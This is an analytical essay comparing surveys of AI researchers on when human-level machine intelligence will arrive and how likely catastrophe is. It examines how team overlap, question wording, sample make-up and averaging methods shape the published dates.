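# Surveys of AI researchers on timelines and extinction risk: how far they agree

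## The surveys, whom they asked, and how independent they are

In surveys of AI researchers, people who build or study artificial intelligence estimate when machines will be able to do all the work that people do, and what would follow for humanity. The first survey dates from 1972, but most of the ones people still cite date from 2012 or later. Some have had a large audience. The paper on the 2016 round of the longest-running series was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

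Surveys usually call the milestone high-level or human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do all or nearly all human work. Each team defines it slightly differently, so a date for HLMI means little without that team's definition.

The surveys agree loosely on dates. Teams that asked technical researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) between 2013 and 2022 mostly found even odds of it arriving by a date between 2050 and 2065, though the 2023 round of one of these survey series gave 2047. The surveys also find that the typical researcher gives catastrophe a small but nonzero chance. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the teams borrowed questions from one another and some share authors. Researchers within any single survey also disagree with each other far more than the surveys do. Even perfect agreement would show only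 what researchers believe, not whether they are right.

### Who asked whom

Much of this literature began in Oxford. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey of four groups that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, when both worked at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, started the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) covers its first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, whose view AI Impacts sums up as "sooner than we thought" in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey from the Centre for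 the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Other people ran separate surveys. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI); *Etzioni 2016 survey* (AI Impacts, 2019) describes the poll. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) compared the opinions of AI and robotics researchers with those of a news site's readers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at conferences.

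The remaining surveys are about opinions more than dates. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with a list of statements. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed the attitudes of more than 4,000 researchers for University College London (UCL). AAAI (2025) collected 475 responses to accompany a report on the future of the field.

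| Survey | Asked | Population | Respondents | Response rate | Form of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Nov 2012 – May 2013 | Two conference groups, a Greek AI society, the 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 | 31% | Year by which HLMI is 10%, 50%, 90% likely |
| Etzioni's poll | Mar 2016 | AAAI Fellows | 80 | 41% | One question on superintelligence, four answer options |
| ESPAI 2016, Grace and colleagues | May – June 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences (NIPS, ICML) | 352 | 21% | HLMI and full automation of labor; years for given probabilities, or the reverse |
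| Walsh | Jan – Feb 2017 | AI authors; robotics experts; news-site readers | 200; 101; 548 | Not reported | Müller and Bostrom's HLMI question, with listed dates |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | July – Aug 2018 | Attendees at ICML, IJCAI and a human-level AI conference | 164 | 40% | Years until AI can do 50%, 90%, 99% of paid human tasks |
| GovAI, Zhang and colleagues | Sept – Oct 2019, part redone Mar 2020 | Authors at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML | 524, of whom 296 in the forecasts | 20% | As ESPAI 2016, with a new definition of HLMI |
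| NLP Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues | May – June 2022 | Authors of two or more recent NLP papers | 327 | About 5% of those eligible | Agree or disagree; no dates |
| ESPAI 2022, Grace and colleagues | June – Aug 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | — | As ESPAI 2016 |
| ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | As ESPAI 2016, with additions |
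| UCL, O'Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | AI researchers | More than 4,000 | About 4% | Attitudes, partly matched to surveys of the UK public |
| AAAI community survey | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | AAAI community, about 20% students | 475 | — | Opinions, e.g. how likely a given route is to reach general intelligence |

A response rate is the share of invited people who answered, but the teams calculate it differently. GovAI's 20% is 524 replies from 2,652 authors. Many of those who replied skipped the forecasting questions, and a few gave probabilities that fell over time or text instead of numbers, so the published timeline comes from 296 people, or 11% of those invited. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) divides its 2,778 replies by 18,459 working email addresses. Michael and colleagues sent personal invitations to some senior authors, but they also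 recruited through open calls on a society's mailing list, on Twitter and at a conference. Because the number of people invited is unclear, they instead calculated that their 327 eligible respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 people who met the criterion.

The last two rows are also easy to misread. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 76% of the AAAI respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-like ability. This opinion about a method neither confirms nor contradicts any forecast date, since someone who holds it can still expect AGI in ten years by another route.

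### What would count as agreement

Similar medians are easy to find among these surveys, but how much they matter depends on why they are similar. Two surveys converge, in the strict sense, when separate teams ask similar people the same question at about the same time and get similar answers. If any of these conditions isn't met, the similarity may have another explanation. If the questions differ, for example, the effect of that difference may have offset a real difference in opinion. If one team ran both surveys, its sampling and analysis methods may have produced the similarity.

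Surveys are independent here if they have separate teams, respondents and analysis. A team that wants to ask the same question as an earlier survey has to borrow it. That is as reasonable as repeating another laboratory's experiment, but it can't test the question itself. If some phrase in the definition of HLMI leads people to give dates closer to the middle of the century, it will affect the second sample too.

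A narrow confidence interval also doesn't show that respondents agree, though charts make it easy to read it that way. The interval measures how precisely a survey estimates the average answer. More respondents make it narrower, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, without reducing the spread of opinion. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the years that respondents gave for an even chance of HLMI had a standard deviation of 153 years, in large part because of a few very late answers. With some 160 usable answers, the standard error of the average is about 12 years. A hundred times as many respondents with the same spread of opinion would reduce it to just over one year, but they would disagree just as much. Grace and colleagues say the band in their 2023 chart is thinner than in 2022 because of the larger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging".

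Individual forecasts vary widely. In the 2016 data, the blog Slate Star Codex found several experts who were practically certain of strong AI by 2035 and others who gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. AI Impacts noted that these respondents don't seem to know how much they disagree. Michael and colleagues tested something close to this by asking NLP researchers to guess how others in their field would answer. The guesses were often far off. In particular, the researchers greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem. A researcher's sense of what "the field thinks" is therefore poor evidence of consensus, which is a good reason to run surveys.

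### Shared authors and shared questions

The GovAI survey and ESPAI 2016 are the clearest example of surveys that are not independent. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, and both teams sampled authors from the same two conference series. Of GovAI's 22 questions about narrower milestones, such as writing a bestseller, 18 came from ESPAI. The GovAI team also recontacted all 352 of the 2016 respondents, in addition to its new sample. A companion paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, uses the same 524 respondents as the GovAI paper, so the two should be counted as one survey.

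Yet on the central question, GovAI's new respondents saw a different definition. In ESPAI 2016, HLMI arrives when machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". GovAI required only that machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and did not mention cost. For this reason, AI Impacts, in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, considers much of the GovAI data not directly comparable. The two surveys gave almost the same year for a 50% chance of HLMI, 2058 in the 2016 survey (as Zhang and colleagues recalculated it) and 2060 in the 2019 survey. Opinion may have been stable, as Zhang and colleagues read the result, but GovAI's milestone is easier, so people whose views had not changed should have given an earlier date for it.

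Grace and colleagues had themselves borrowed from earlier work. They consulted all the earlier surveys and based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's, making it more demanding. They thank Nick Bostrom "for inspiring this work", and three of the five authors list the Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation. They don't discuss where their scale for good and bad outcomes came from, but judging by the labels, it almost certainly came from Müller and Bostrom too. Müller and Bostrom had respondents divide 100% among "Extremely good", "On balance good", "More or less neutral", "On balance bad" and "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Grace and colleagues use the same five steps, but shorten the middle one to "Neutral" and change the example at the bottom to human extinction. GovAI used the scale again, keeping extinction as the example. All three teams therefore asked practically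 the same question to get their figures for how badly things might go.

Even researchers outside this circle drew on its work. Walsh reused Müller and Bostrom's HLMI question, and Etzioni used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, at Auburn University, are probably the most independent of those who asked for dates. They avoided the term HLMI and asked what share of people's paid tasks AI could do. But they fitted curves to the answers as Grace and colleagues had, and they thank Zhang for comments. Because they worded their question differently, comparing their dates with the others' takes a good deal of guesswork.

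The later ESPAI rounds were designed to repeat the earlier survey with almost identical questions, so they are useful for tracking change but do not independently confirm the first round.

### What the choice of population does

Even before 2012, when samples were small and mostly came from single events, results visibly depended on who answered. Zhang and colleagues count 19 surveys on HLMI timelines since 1972, and Müller and Bostrom describe the main early ones. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, whose most common answers for adult human-level computing were fifty years and more than fifty. In 2006, organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop asked 123 people when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never. In 2009, Baum and colleagues surveyed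 21 people at a conference on AGI, who gave machines an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040 and of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Sandberg and Bostrom got a date of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence from 35 people at a 2011 conference. The questions were worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the 2006 and 2009 answers.

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to get a broader sample. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and asked respondents for the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming no major disruption to science. The years below are medians among those who named a year.

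| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Philosophy and Theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
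| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The mean year given for a 50% chance is 2081, much later than the median of 2040. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but couldn't give an equally extreme early answer, so a few distant answers make the mean much later. Both figures exclude respondents who answered "never", who were 4% for a 50% chance and 16.5% for a 90% chance.

The standard objection concerns who responded. Two thirds of the replies came from the two groups of conference attendees, whose conferences Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Walsh points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that people who work on AGI are likely to be predisposed to an early date. They were also the most likely to reply. The table supports this objection, since the AGI group's median was 2040, the same as the pooled median, while the other groups'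 medians were 2048 or 2050. So 2040, the figure usually quoted, is a poor summary of what the other three groups thought.

The objection works less well against the philosophy and theory conference. Müller and Bostrom say its participants mostly did not do technical work but were often critical of claims that AI will progress easily, and their estimate of 2048 is close to the technical groups' 2050. The problem also shifts the estimate by only about ten years, on a question where individual answers differ by generations.

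Etzioni suspected the same bias and surveyed AAAI Fellows, who have long records in the field. AAAI sent 193 of them one question, asking when we will achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline that the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

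Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Dafoe also worked on ESPAI and the GovAI survey, and Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had taken part in Etzioni's poll. Etzioni had asked about dates and drawn conclusions about danger by treating anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon. That inference fails for at least one respondent, because Russell answered "more than 25 years" and worries about the risk. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an insult to Bostrom, but maintained that his article had offered unique data.

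Dafoe and Russell are right on the main point. They also say that Etzioni's results are "entirely consistent" with Müller and Bostrom's, which is true but shows little. The most-cited authors in the earlier survey had given 2050 for an even chance of HLMI, so one would expect most Fellows to pick "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, which is harder. But in 2016 that option covered every date after 2041, and very few sets of opinions would have been inconsistent with it. Walsh thought it hard to conclude much from such coarse answers. Only the share who said never stands out. It was a quarter, well above the share in Müller and Bostrom's survey, though the whole difference could be due to superintelligence being a higher bar.

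Walsh's own survey is more informative because he asked different people the same HLMI question. He surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of *The Conversation* who followed a link in an article about a program beating top poker players.

| Median year for HLMI | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
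| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The two expert groups gave similar dates, while the readers' date at the 50% mark was more than twenty years earlier. The readers had chosen to take part and had just read about an AI triumph, so they probably don't represent the general public. Walsh noticed that Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who gave 2040, answered much more like his non-experts than like his experts.

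The AGI conferences account for only about half of the gap between the two surveys. Without them, the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey still said 2050, eleven years before Walsh's AI experts. The rest of the gap could be chance, since that group had only 29 people. It could also come from the format, since Walsh offered a short list of dates while Müller and Bostrom let people pick any year. A general shift in opinion between 2013 and 2017 seems a less likely explanation, because deep learning had great successes in those years and Walsh had expected them to lead to earlier dates.

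Walsh and ESPAI 2016 come closest to convergence in the strict sense. The teams were separate, did their fieldwork about eight months apart, and both surveyed published researchers. Grace and colleagues give their own respondents' date as 2057 (their headline figure of 45 years would make it 2061), call Walsh's question "almost identical", and conclude that their results hold up beyond machine learning. But they explain in the supplement that their definition of HLMI is more demanding, and that surveys with easier definitions should, other things being equal, get earlier dates. Walsh used the easier definition and got dates that were the same or slightly later. The match therefore supports much less than it first seems to, because either the two populations differ, with machine learning researchers expecting earlier dates, or respondents don't pay much attention to the definition.

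Differences between academic specialities may not be the most important ones. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added four venues to their original two and found similar opinions there, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that attendees of a conference devoted to human-level AI expected everything sooner. The gap by region was larger than any of these. In ESPAI 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. Grace and colleagues note that the difference between their results and Walsh's is tiny by comparison. The regional make-up of a sample therefore matters a great deal, and it varies between surveys. Among Michael and colleagues' respondents 58% were from the United States, against 35% of the members of the field's main society,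 and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* puts the North American share of the AAAI survey at 53%. If either survey had asked for a date, the make-up of its sample alone might well have produced a later one than ESPAI's.

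## How wording and aggregation change the timeline

A date such as 2047 depends on the definition respondents read, the format of the question, and the method used to combine their answers into one curve. Changing any of these can move the date, sometimes by decades, even if respondents' opinions stay the same.

### What counts as HLMI

The three best-known definitions of HLMI differ in how much work machines must be able to do and how well they must do it. The comparison should also include the questions Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about shares of paid tasks.

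| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Standard they must meet | Must they be cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | No |
| ESPAI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes |
| GovAI, Zhang and colleagues | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task in 2019 | No |
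| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do | At or above the level of a typical human | No |

ESPAI has the strictest definition. HLMI has not been reached if people still do even one task better or more cheaply than machines, though respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Zhang and colleagues took their tasks from O*NET, a widely used database of what current occupations require, and their definition allows people to remain better at almost a tenth of them. Müller and Bostrom's definition allows people to remain better at nearly half of all professions.

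GovAI's easier definition did not produce an earlier date than ESPAI 2016's, but a comparison within the GovAI survey does show a gap. The 49 people whom the team recontacted and matched to their 2016 answers saw the old ESPAI definition, and their date was 2076, sixteen years later than the new respondents' 2060. The harder definition may explain this gap, but people were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those 49 had already leaned slightly late in 2016.

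Gruetzemacher and colleagues provide a better test because the same people gave dates for several thresholds. They approached conference attendees at random, and 164 completed the survey. Of these, 119 came from the two mainstream conferences (ICML and IJCAI) and 45 from the one on human-level AI. The questions were about tasks rather than jobs. For example, a system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

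The median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 21.5% of all paid human tasks already, 40% within five years and 60% within ten, although individual answers covered the whole range. Asked when there would be an even chance that AI systems could between them do a given share of the tasks, respondents gave median answers of 10 years for 50% of tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. On these medians, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. When the question required a single broadly capable system, the median for 90% rose to 32.5 years, while the median for 99% stayed at 50.

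That is hard to reconcile with GovAI and ESPAI 2016, where "more than 90%" and "every task" led to the same date. The most likely reason for the difference is that Gruetzemacher's respondents went through the thresholds in ascending order and could see that each was higher than the last. People who see only one definition have nothing to compare it with and probably answer a vaguer question about machines that match humans. If so, the exact wording of a definition is a poor guide to what respondents had in mind.

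Surveys with similar thresholds can also produce different dates. A 25-year wait from 2018 gives 2043, well before the 2060 that GovAI's respondents gave for about the same share of tasks. Part of that difference comes from the attendees of the human-level AI conference, who expected to wait only about half as long for the 90% threshold as the other respondents, even after controlling for job, region and gender.

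### Tasks or occupations

The largest effect of wording in any of these surveys is in ESPAI, which asks a second question about machines overtaking people. This question is about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues assigned their questions at random, so the HLMI and FAOL groups should have held the same views on average. Yet the 1,714 usable HLMI forecasts combined to a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 for FAOL combined to a 50% chance by 2116.

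Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly so. Yet the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is 69 years, and it was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for it. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the presentation changed the answer. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than this reasoning suggests. The questions differed in other ways too. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL question came at the end of a series in which respondents first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an existing occupation likely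 to be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it.

Random assignment rules out a difference between the two groups of people as the cause, but the wording, the instruction and the lead-in all changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The instruction seems unlikely to explain much of the gap, because respondents would have to think a major disruption very likely for it to add 69 years. The lead-in is a more likely explanation, since someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate already has a late date in mind. But it can't be the only cause, because the combined dates for surgeons and AI researchers were also later than the HLMI date, and respondents gave those before they were asked about the last occupation. Picturing a whole job rather than a task apparently makes automation seem further off. Asking some people the FAOL question without the lead-in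 would help show how much the lead-in matters.

The blogger thezvi writes in *AI Impacts Survey* that the contrast between 2047 and 2116 "makes no sense". Thezvi thinks researchers were probably thinking more clearly about tasks, and would therefore use 2047 and compare 2116 only with answers to similar wordings in other years. This may be right about the future, but it is a weak argument about what researchers believe, because it rests on which answer thezvi finds more plausible and treats the other as a mistake.

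Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, say the gap exists because FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the definition of FAOL doesn't require deployment, and both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", though respondents may have ignored it.

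Articles that cite the 2023 survey tend to leave out the later date, the one for FAOL. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, looked at 20 such articles. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

Grace and colleagues also randomised the form of the answer. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely (fixed probabilities). The other half said how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years under fixed probabilities and 34 years under fixed years, although a person with a settled forecast would describe the same curve either way.

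The mismatch appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. In Adamczewski's tables, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years had a median answer of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Among those given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Since 40 years was the latest date asked about, around half of the fixed-years group never gave a probability above 50%, and their dates for a 50% chance come largely from the fitted curve.

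Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 2019, with 139 people answering in one form and 150 in the other. They describe the timelines under fixed probabilities as 57% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.570 on a logarithmic scale means those timelines were about 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They also ask anyone who cites the result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The ESPAI result is much better supported, with more than 800 people in each group and the same pattern in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It is still unknown why the effect occurs or which form gives more accurate forecasts.

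The published date of 2047 therefore combines answers from two groups, which separately imply 2040 and 2057. Combining them is reasonable when nobody knows which question form is better. But the 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues attribute to framing effects within one definition.

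Question wording also affects comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom, Walsh, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues all asked for years at fixed probabilities, the form that produces earlier dates in ESPAI, so their results should be compared only with the half of ESPAI's respondents who were asked the same way. The difference in wording probably explains some more of the gap between Gruetzemacher's survey and GovAI's. Walsh's AI experts matched the blended date from ESPAI 2016, but the fixed-probabilities half must have given an earlier date, so the agreement between the two surveys looks weaker on this comparison.

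### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts fit a gamma curve to those points, which is a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100% and is defined by two numbers, its shape and its scale. They choose the two numbers that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. They then combine everyone's curves into one.

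Fitting the curves loses some information. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points, and Adamczewski shows a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. A gamma curve also eventually reaches practically 100%, so it can't represent the belief that HLMI may never come. In 2023 Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years. The combined result hardly moved, though, when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

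Combining the curves is where the choice of method can matter. Grace and colleagues use the mean. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability of HLMI by year t, and there are n people, the combined probability is

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The alternative is to take the median of the same probabilities in each year. Suppose that three invented researchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have these curves:

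| Chance of HLMI by | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 80% | 14% | 11% | 35% | 14% |
| 2060 | 100% | 28% | 22% | 50% | 28% |
| 2100 | 100% | 50% | 40% | 63% | 50% |
| 2150 | 100% | 68% | 57% | 75% | 68% |

For the same three people with the same beliefs, the mean reaches 50% in 2060 and the median reaches it in 2100. Ana's certainty contributes 33 of the mean's 50 percentage points by 2060. The median is Ben's estimate, and it would not change if Ana were much less sure, as long as her estimate stayed above his. Neither method is wrong, but the mean gives a confident minority more influence, which is good if they know something and bad if they are merely overconfident.

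Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse, because a few distant answers dominate the average, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. In the 2023 data, the average wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) among people who answered in years is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70.

With the real HLMI forecasts, the mean and the median give similar dates for a 50% chance. They differ mainly at the ends, where the median curve starts lower and finishes higher, which makes the forecast look more certain. For FAOL by 2080 and 2100, however, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so an average between them matches very few respondents' views.

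GovAI used a third method. Zhang and colleagues took the median shape and the median scale of the respondents' gamma curves and drew a single curve from the two. This departed from their preregistered plan, but they cite evidence that it forecasts better and is less sensitive to outliers, and they checked the result against the mean. Applied to the ESPAI 2016 data, their method gives a 50% date for HLMI of 2058, while Grace and colleagues' mean gives 2061. The choice of method affects the 10% date more, which is 2032 by GovAI's method and 2025 by the mean.

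Adamczewski's own version changes the averaging and also treats the HLMI and FAOL questions as two framings of one question. It gives them equal weight and takes the median across all the answers.

| Analysis of ESPAI 2023 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

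(The FAOL figure for 50% comes from his rerun of the original method and differs slightly from the published 2116.) Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 must come from merging the questions, because switching to the median barely changes the 50% date for either question alone. The switch matters at high probabilities. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either separate forecast.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, which he calls a reasonable option, and only moderate confidence in merging the two questions. He chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes it across probabilities or across years. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance than an ordinary mean does. It doesn't work on these data because many of the fitted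 curves are practically at 0% or 100%.

One argument for merging is that the original analysis already blends fixed years with fixed probabilities, despite the large gap between them, so for consistency it should also blend tasks with occupations. That is a fair point, but if the lead-in to the FAOL question distorts the answers, merging carries half of that distortion into the headline estimate. The most useful change is to show how far respondents disagree, and it is also the change in which Adamczewski has most confidence. The middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%, and no choice of average narrows that range.

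### Questions that ask for no date

Some widely quoted results come from questions that don't mention a timeline. The best known is from the AAAI survey, in which 76% of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the accompanying report, which covers 17 topics (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025).

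Of the respondents, 67% worked in academia and only 19% in corporate research, so researchers at the companies that do most of the scaling were at most a small part of the sample. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. The Decoder took it to mean language models in its headline, but it could cover much more, and respondents may have disagreed about how much a method can change before it is no longer current.

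Such doubts are compatible with a date like 2047. A hypothetical researcher might give a 15% chance that scaled-up versions of today's methods will produce HLMI by 2047, and a 35% chance that some newer method will do so first. This person would call scaling "unlikely" to succeed but still give HLMI even odds by 2047. HLMI and AGI also aren't quite the same, since a large collection of specialised machines could in principle do every task without any one of them being generally intelligent.

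The AAAI result still has some bearing on timelines. People who doubt that scaling is enough probably expect a longer wait, on average, than people who think it is, and a survey that asked the same respondents about both scaling and timelines could measure the difference. But opinions that sound opposed can be compatible when neither includes a date. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers called AGI inevitable. A person could agree with them, share the doubts about scaling held by 76% in the AAAI survey, and expect to wait ten years or two hundred.

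## Whether researchers' timelines have shortened

Researchers' forecasts for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then shifted earlier by 13 years in little more than a year. That shift was probably a real change of opinion. It is the only large one on record, and there is little evidence on what has happened since 2023.

### How an average can change

The average forecast can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of a field expects HLMI in 2040 and the other half in 2080, which gives an average of 2060. If newcomers raise the share who say 2040 to three quarters, the average drops to 2050. Changing a survey's definitions or the order of its questions can also change the average.

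ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that it puts the same questions to a new sample each round. Its results describe the field at the time of each round, newcomers included, but show only the net change between rounds. A panel survey questions the same people each time, so newcomers can't cause a change in the results, and the answers show how many individuals moved and in which direction. But panels shrink as people stop replying, and they become less typical of a young field that many researchers join every year.

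### From 2016 to 2022

The table gives the combined forecasts from the three ESPAI rounds, with the wait counted from the year of the survey.

| ESPAI round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | Wait for 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Wait for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years | 2036 | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 years | 2050 | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years | 2037 | 2116 | 93 years |

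(For FAOL in 2016, Grace and colleagues give 2136 in their text and 2138 in an appendix.)

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell by seven years. Six of those years had passed in the meantime, so the date they expected HLMI to arrive moved only one year earlier.

The FAOL date moved 28 years further into the future over the same period. Since ESPAI assigns people to the two questions at random, a general change in researchers' views should have moved both dates in the same direction. Much of the movement is probably noise, because the FAOL samples were small (97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022) and a few people with very distant dates can shift an average like this a long way.

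GovAI's 2019 survey falls in the middle of this quiet period, and its new respondents' date of 2060 fits the pattern, though they saw an easier definition. Zhang and colleagues also recontacted respondents from 2016 and got 84 replies. The 49 people they could match to earlier answers saw the same definition both times, and their combined date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened the wait from 46 years to 57.

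The panel's shift to a later date is surprising given deep learning's success, but it was not statistically significant, and with 49 people a few large revisions could have produced it. The panel also underrepresented researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia, who made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't. Researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, which may be why the panel's date was already a little late in 2016. This can't explain the later shift, because the same people answered both times. The panel doesn't establish that researchers had grown more sceptical by 2019, but it also doesn't support the idea that they were shortening their timelines.

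Researchers did change their forecasts for particular tasks, though not for HLMI. GovAI's respondents gave AI even odds of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2059 date from the 2016 data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because of progress in language processing with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots.

### The fall after ChatGPT

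OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third ESPAI rounds. When AI Impacts ran the third round in October 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 13 years earlier than in the second round, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 48 years earlier.

Different wording is an unlikely cause, since the questions were nearly identical, although AI Impacts changed their order somewhat and added new ones.

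The sample changed more, but the HLMI dates from respondents at the four added venues and the original two differed by only about three months, and their FAOL dates by about six years. People from the added venues made up roughly two fifths of the sample, so even if they gave the earlier dates, they could account for only two or three of the 48 years.

Other differences between the samples look too small as well. Region has one of the largest known effects. In 2023, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so even going from a sample with none of them to one made up entirely of them would not quite produce a 13-year shift. An influx of newcomers doesn't seem to explain the shift either, since time spent in the field had no significant effect on forecasts, though that comparison includes only about 200 people. Completion rates also differed, with 95%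 of respondents finishing the survey in 2023 and 73% in 2022. If the people who gave up in 2022 had unusual views, the two rounds are slightly less alike than they seem.

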